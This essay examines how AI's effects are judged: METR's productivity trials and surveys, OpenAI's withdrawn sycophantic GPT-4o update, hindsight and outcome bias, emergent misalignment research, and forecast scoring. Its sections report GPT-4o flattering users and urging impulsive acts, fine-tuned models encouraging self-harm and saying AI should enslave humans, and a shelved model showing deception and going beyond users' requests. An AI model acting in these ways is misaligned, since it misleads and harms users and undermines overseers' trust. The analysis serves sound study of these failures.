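METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task by themselves for long periods. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

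METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

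Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. But if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. Evidence from the first trial and from an outside reanalysis of the follow-up data suggests that they partly can. The reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a time saving of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

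METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Developers' belief that AI saves them time can therefore prevent the experiment needed to check it. A developer who is sure that AI saves hours won't agree to give up those hours for a test, whether or not the belief is true.

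The figure for returning developers also shows how a wrong belief can go uncorrected. If it is roughly right, late-2025 tools saved these developers about as much time as the whole group had wrongly believed it was saving several months earlier. A developer who kept believing in a 20% saving would have become nearly right without noticing that they had been wrong.

### What workers said a year later

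Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, made in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

A gain in value can differ from a gain in speed because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time needed for a code change, and the engineer makes eight of them while still writing four documents. The original tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, so on those tasks the engineer is 33% more productive. The new set of tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI,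 so on those tasks the gain looks like 50%. If value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of code changes, it rises by 41%.

The gap between gains in speed and gains in value can be far larger when AI quickly does work that was hardly worth doing. A researcher might spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that would once have taken weeks, and truthfully report an enormous gain in speed on a project that barely benefited. The median gain reported by survey respondents was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

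Converting changes in time into speeds makes the survey easier to compare with the two experiments. A task that takes 20% less time gets done at 1.25 times the speed.

| Figure | Change in time per task | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 times |
| First trial, developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 times |
| First trial, measured | +19% | 0.84 times |
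| Follow-up, returning developers, measured | −18% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, new developers, measured | −4% | 1.04 times |

The survey's 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what developers in the first trial believed at the time, and well above the 0.84 the researchers measured. The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, because they were different people with different jobs, and many probably worked on smaller or less familiar projects where AI may have helped more. They were also judging value rather than speed, although METR argues that the two were probably close in the trial because developers didn't seem to change which tasks they did.

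The respondents weren't a representative sample either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. At most, the comparison shows that people looking back on early 2025 gave about the same figure as people had given at the time, even though METR had published its contrary result in between.

It is also unclear whether the respondents accurately remembered their experience of 2025. They may have started from their present estimate and reduced it to allow for a year of progress, as Ross's theory of how people recall past attitudes suggests. METR hopes to survey the same people again and could then compare their forecast of 2.5 with what they later report, but both figures would be self-reports.

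METR checked for careless answers and removed 10 of 359 respondents. Most people's answers were reasonably consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. One question asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value the person would have produced without AI. METR had designed the two questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

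METR doubted most of the highest answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, and thought a fifth was producing a great deal of work but not ten times the value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

### Why METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates

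METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They may have known from the first trial that developers tend to overestimate AI's help, and lowered their answers accordingly. If so, a published measurement improved their judgment in a way their own work could not have.

The staff may also have lowered their answers too much. METR measured the gap of about 40 percentage points once, with 16 developers and tools that people no longer use, so someone who subtracts that much from every estimate could miss a real gain. Alternatively, the staff may do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but says it can offer little support for it.

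An earlier analysis of seven technical staff doesn't settle the question. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared this with the time staff spent. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Several staff members also estimated their own savings over a few days, and every estimate was lower than the model-based one.

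That fits the idea that METR's staff are cautious, but the model probably overestimated. It tended to count abandoned work as successful, and it didn't account for specialists working faster than a typical engineer. Some of the work also had little value. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, about half of the estimated time was for work the person wouldn't have done without AI. METR had checked the model against 34 estimates by people, but the accuracy of such estimates is what is in question. A better test would give METR staff and other developers the same tasks, with and without AI, and compare each group's estimates with the measured times.

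### Measurements later in 2026

AI companies use estimates like these to judge how close they are to AI that speeds up its own development. Such AI could leave less time to find and fix safety problems. Anthropic included a survey of its employees in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

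Other evidence doesn't rely on self-reports but requires assumptions. In July, Kwa (2026) took Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

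METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate, as reported by Lorica in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The figure varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is of a whole company's progress, so it can't show whether individual employees judge their own gains correctly.

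METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, is the newest experiment and again uses random assignment. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

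This design solves two problems with the follow-up, because participants can't hold back tasks and nobody has to work without AI. But it measures how much faster people work with one model than with another, and the original question was how much faster they work with AI than without it. Suppose users of the older model believe that it doubles their speed. They might multiply 2 by the experiment's 1.8 and conclude that the newer model makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. The 2 would still be a guess, because nobody did the work without AI.

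## OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

The programmers in METR's trial could not see how long a task would have taken without AI. ChatGPT users had a much easier comparison in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They had used the previous version only days before, and many noticed at once that the new one praised them lavishly. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days and then published a detailed account of why it had approved the update.

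### How users' ratings encouraged flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

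Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The reward model in the robot experiment learned from comparisons between two clips, but this one would have learned from ratings of single answers. Lambert finds it obvious that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with the buttons, where someone who asks about their own business idea also grades the reply.

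The new signal could change the model's behaviour without any change in the older ones. Suppose training combines a main reward with a thumbs reward that has weight $w$:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$. The frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58 when $w$ is 0.2, but the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65 when $w$ is 0.5. The two tie when $w$ is about 0.43.

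Among other changes, the GPT-4o update altered how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

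None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's impressions against favourable measurements, and it launched the update because the trial users had responded well. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the measurements.

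Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

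Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. But employees interviewed months later may remember a clearer warning than they gave, and a company explaining a bad launch has a reason to describe the warning as vague. Slack messages are dated, so OpenAI could probably settle the question by publishing them.

### Five days from rollout to rollback

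OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its full review on Friday 2 May.

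These events can be read as a case where the correction loop worked. Users could recognise the fault from a single reply, and they knew what ChatGPT had been like the week before. OpenAI still had the old version, so it could restore it without training a new one. In terms of the model of accumulating errors described earlier, exposure, recognition and repair were all high. Lambert thought OpenAI handled its response very well.

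Later reporting better supports the other reading, that OpenAI noticed and corrected its mistake only because the fault was so conspicuous. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing the April model with its predecessor showed how much flattery OpenAI had just added, but not how much the predecessor already had.

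More serious effects took longer to recognise. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died.

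These cases don't show that ChatGPT caused each crisis, and many had nothing to do with the few days when the April update was live. But they suggest why complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm. Someone who asks about soggy cereal as a joke can tell that the praise is absurd, but someone who sincerely believes they have made a great discovery may take it as confirmation.

### Judging a decision by its result

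In its review, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". That may be right, but OpenAI already knew how the launch had gone, so its verdict could reflect outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for outcome bias by giving people the facts the decision-maker had, plus the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. His doctor decided to operate, although 8% of patients died from the operation. The decision looks sensible on these figures, because even if only the survivors gained the five years, the average patient would live another 13.8 years with the operation and 10 without it.

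Twenty students rated the doctor's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs of medical decisions, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The true effect is probably larger, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

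*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Only 44 people said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they gave average ratings of 1.71 for success and 0.96 for failure. Most participants apparently thought the outcome should count, so reviewers who are told to ignore it may disagree with the instruction as well as forget it.

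Neither study included people who didn't know the result, so it's unclear whether success makes a decision look better or failure makes it look worse. The effect may also vary by topic. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to reproduce outcome bias in judgments of whether a decision was ethical.

Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result gives us some reason to suspect a bad decision. Outsiders are in this position with the release of GPT-4o, because they don't know how many testers objected or how strongly. OpenAI can look this up, so it has less reason to judge the decision by its result.

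### Whether the testers' unease was a warning

OpenAI later concluded that its testers "were hinting at something important". But their remarks may have seemed important only after the model's flaw was known, just as details of the Gurkha war seemed important to Fischhoff's readers once they thought they knew who had won.

Whether the remarks deserved more weight at the time depends on how often testers felt the same unease before launches that went well. Lambert writes that odd-seeming models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Suppose a company has launched 20 updates, two of which went badly, and its testers were uneasy before both. Their unease would be stronger evidence of a problem if they had rarely felt it before the other 18.

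| | Testers who are rarely uneasy | Testers who are often uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy before bad launches | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Uneasy before good launches | 2 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Chance of a bad launch when testers are uneasy | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

Without hearing from the testers, the company would put the chance of a bad launch at 10%. Unease from the first group would raise it to 50%, but unease from the second would barely change it.

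Suppose also that a bad launch does five times as much harm as holding an update back, so the company should wait whenever the chance of a bad launch is above 20%. Ignoring the first group would then be a misjudgment, but ignoring the second would be reasonable, even if the launch failed in the same way. If a bad launch did ten times as much harm as waiting, the company should wait in both cases.

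OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had been uneasy before other launches. Even a complete record might not show whether their unease was a reliable warning, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Testers who raise false alarms before half of all good launches would still have about a one in 16 chance of raising none before four good launches in a row.

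A stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on the testers, is that OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy before the launch despite having good reason to. The Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Not measuring it was a misjudgment by OpenAI's own standard, and would have been even if users had loved the update.

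### Lessons from a single failure

OpenAI was less certain about the cause than about the events. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller review lists several changes that "may have played a part" and calls this an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

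One way to separate the causes would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but the review reports no such experiment. When OpenAI later investigated its models' mentions of goblins, it measured how often the reward it suspected had favoured creature words. Its explanation of the goblins therefore had much firmer support.

The lesson about testers is also uncertain. OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions. That would help if its testers are like the first group in the example, but would mostly delay good updates if they are like the second. OpenAI can't determine which group its testers resemble by reviewing one failed launch. Companies seldom investigate decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey observe of policy decisions in general, so they rarely collect the cases they would need for comparison.

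### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases for these reasons even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was only qualitative. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and to announce even small changes.

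There is some evidence that the new tests had an effect. Wizwand's leaderboard *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2, or 64% lower, for the main version of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. But OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the model may have improved more on the kinds of conversation in the test than on others.

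OpenAI was slower to make another correction. The May review mentioned research on emotional reliance that was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI described new tests for emotional reliance in an addendum to GPT-5's safety report, which covered a model launched in October.

Complaints had pushed OpenAI away from flattery in April, but a few months later complaints were pushing it back towards flattery. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. According to a company announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company made the model warmer and added phrases such as "Good question", and its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

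Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had made the April update look good.

A year later, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The lawsuits show that the dispute over agreeableness continued, but they are weak evidence that the repairs failed, because no court has ruled on the claims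 and conversations from before the repairs could support many of them.

The best evidence of a lasting change is that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) adds that Astra was more capable than earlier models but worse than its predecessor in these two respects. OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress in early 2025, but poor results on such tests helped stop this launch.

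A security incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could explain OpenAI's decision at least as well as the promise it made after the flattery episode, 16 months before the decision. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the incident, and by September it also had an evaluation that could block a model even from use inside the company.

Astra was also an easier case than the GPT-4o update, because its test results were bad. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh good test results, the decision it says it got wrong in 2025. OpenAI never released Astra, so nobody will find out from users whether holding it back was necessary.

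## Predictions about AI written down before the result

If each of OpenAI's testers had written down their estimate of how likely a serious problem was before GPT-4o launched, the company could later have compared those estimates with what happened. Researchers need the same kind of record for experiments, because a finding tends to look obvious once people know it.

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff asked people how likely an experiment's first result was to come up again if scientists repeated the experiment. People who had learned the first result gave higher probabilities than people who only considered it as one possibility. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments had tested judgments of past events, but here knowing one result changed people's predictions of later ones. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) tested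 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who knows the result will give a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time.

Hindsight bias is a modest effect, but researchers who forget that a model surprised them have less reason to look for what they misunderstood about how models work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* warns that seeing the past as unsurprising could lead to many surprises in the future.

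### What to write down

Suppose a company wants to predict whether its next chatbot will flatter users more than the current one does. To check the prediction later, it needs to record five things:

1. An exact question. "Will it be too flattering?" leaves room for argument. "Will it praise more of these 200 bad business plans than the current model does?" has one answer.
2. A probability. "Probably not" could mean 10% or 45%, and people can choose between them once they know the result.
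3. The reasons for that probability.
4. The date, in a file that nobody can change without leaving a trace.
5. A rule for deciding the result, including who runs the test, which version of the model they use and what happens if the test breaks.

Reasons are easy to leave out of a prediction, but they make it easier to learn from an error. A team might put the chance that a model becomes more flattering at only 10%, and note that this is because the team removed the reward based on thumbs-up ratings. If flattery then rises, the team knows to look for another cause. A team that wrote down only "10%" learns much less, because events given a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten.

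### A surprising result from insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o further on ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Answers from models trained this way have included encouragement to self-harm and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

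In conference slides on *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues describe a coincidental discovery during a project on whether models are aware of their own learned behaviour. When they asked the model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, its output was "No".

Before publishing, the team asked experts what they would have expected. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts' responses showed the result was highly unexpected, and treats this as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding. The paper's summary of the survey doesn't include the number of experts or their estimates, so it is better evidence that they were surprised than of how surprised they were. Experts who are shown a single startling result and asked whether it surprises them can also guess that it is real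 and that the researchers found it remarkable. A list that mixes the real result with plausible false ones is a fairer test.

Even so, the survey helps answer whether the result was surprising, a question nobody could have settled later. In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version of the paper that went to Nature, one referee called the result very surprising. Another at first called it original but of questionable significance, then argued in the second round that it wasn't surprising, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. On this view, training on a narrow set of bad examples could plausibly switch off refusals everywhere.

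The 2024 finding may have made the new result predictable, or only easy to explain afterwards. The survey suggests the second, since the 2024 paper was available to the experts and the result still surprised them. This isn't proof, because they may have known the paper and failed to draw the right conclusion. Betley and colleagues also dispute the explanation, because models they had trained simply to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the ones trained on insecure code.

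The survey can't show how often experts fail to predict experiments, because the researchers asked about a result that had already surprised them. Experts would presumably have done better on a more ordinary one. Measuring their usual accuracy would require asking them to predict a series of experiments before anyone knew the results.

People who find a result unsurprising can make their view testable by predicting the next one. A critic commenting on Turner and colleagues' post argued that training spreads any concept to related ones, and that misalignment is not special in this respect. To test this account, the critic predicted, among other things, that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, would need many fewer training steps to start giving misaligned answers. "Many fewer" is vague and the prediction has no probability attached, but it could turn out to be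 wrong, unlike a claim made after the result that it was obvious all along.

### Smaller effects on the preregistered questions

Betley and colleagues also preregistered 48 questions and tested the models on them, in addition to the eight questions they had selected for their main results. According to the critic, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions but only 5.7% on the preregistered ones. The critic calls the latter rate indistinguishable from the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o trained only to comply with harmful requests. A Nature referee noted that rates on the preregistered questions were about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o, and asked for a larger set of questions.

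We would expect a gap in this direction if researchers chose questions after seeing which ones produced striking answers. Some questions draw out more misalignment than others, and some do so only by luck in the first round of testing. The critic complained that the team had not shared how it chose the eight questions.

In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues said the preregistered questions were meant to show that the effect wasn't an artefact of the other eight. They argued that the exact rate matters little, because it varies with the model and the question, and because a model that urges suicide is dangerous even if it does so in only a few answers in a hundred. They also reported much higher rates on the preregistered questions for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and clear increases on two standard benchmarks with many more questions.

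The GPT-4.1 result answers the criticism well, but another part of the reply is weaker. The team pointed to later work that found misalignment rates of up to 40%, including a study by Turner and colleagues, but that study used the same eight selected questions. It shows that other training data can produce a stronger effect, but it doesn't show how much the choice of questions inflates the rate.

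The effect seems real, but 20% is a poor estimate of how often the original GPT-4o model would misbehave on a new question. Without the second set, readers would have had only the higher figure. A company deciding whether to release a model could similarly underestimate misbehavior by choosing test questions on which earlier versions happened to do well.

### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

The experts in the survey judged a single result, but the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts on many questions and scored them later. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had 172 questions, and by 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38.

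A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Experts had given it an 8.6% chance, for a score of about 0.84.

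The table shows the same calculation for three benchmarks on which language models also did better than expected. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
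| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups scored far worse on these questions than they would have by answering 50% each time. But these are four questions on which AI beat expectations, so the scores make the forecasters look worse than they were. Each score is also calculated as though one person had given the group's probability.

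The Brier score is useful partly because people can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they think. If someone believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $f$, they should expect a score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so the expected score is lowest when $f$ equals $p$. A reviewer who thinks a launch has a 30% chance of going wrong but writes 10%, perhaps to avoid annoying colleagues, raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

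An accurate score also requires the original probability. If a superforecaster's memory of the Olympiad forecast moved 25% of the way towards the outcome, they would remember the 2.3% as about 27%. The score calculated from that memory would be 0.54, which looks like an ordinary miss on an uncertain question rather than a near-certain forecast that turned out to be wrong.

On some other questions in the tournament, forecasters expected too much technological progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. A forecaster who looked only at the four questions above might decide to expect faster progress in general. People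 tend to remember their most striking failures, and a full record can stop them from drawing too broad a lesson from those.

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. It also found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks such as human extinction. So we can't yet use these scores to decide whose warnings about AI catastrophe to trust.

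### What 28 forecasts reveal together

A single failed forecast is weak evidence of poor judgment unless the forecaster was nearly certain. Someone who gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten not to happen, so it takes many recorded forecasts to tell whether they are overconfident.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked researchers to predict whether a team in Hong Kong would succeed in replicating 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making. Before the results were in, the forecasters read the original articles and the replication plans and gave a probability that each result would hold up. They then bet on the same question with $50 each. A replication counted as successful if it found an effect in the original direction with a *p*-value below 0.05, which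 means that so strong a result would be unlikely if no real effect existed.

The final betting prices implied that about 20 of the 28 experiments (70%) would replicate, and the survey implied 65%. The actual number was 16 (57%). No single failure would have shown that the forecasters trusted published research too much, and anyone could have explained the four missing successes one at a time.

The gap for the betting prices was 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 31, so it could still be due to chance. But Chandrashekar and colleagues note that earlier projects of the same kind, taken together, overestimated replication by 14 points, which makes chance less likely.

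The forecasters also knew little about which experiments would hold up. If we count any probability above 50% as a prediction of success, both the bets and the survey were right about 18 of the 28. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 16. The average Brier scores were 0.22 for the bets and 0.24 for the survey, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Many of these outcomes would probably have seemed easier to predict once the results were known.

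The replication team registered its plans in advance, but Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis of the forecasts, so they advise readers to treat the findings cautiously.

### Whether forecasters changed their views

Showing forecasters an error helps only if they act on it. The best evidence on whether people do this when forecasting AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, in which a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public answers questions repeatedly over several years.

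The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level.

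Superforecasters had underestimated AI more badly in the 2022 tournament, so the larger change in their forecasts is what we'd expect if they had learned from that mistake. But everyone had also seen nine months of new AI systems, and the superforecasters' forecasts started lower, which left more room to raise them. To separate these explanations, the institute could compare the panellists who made the worst AI forecasts in 2022 with those who made the best, and see which group changed its forecasts more.

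Many respondents to the same survey still seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. One question concerned a METR benchmark of the longest software tasks an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. More than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred within 18 days of the survey's start.

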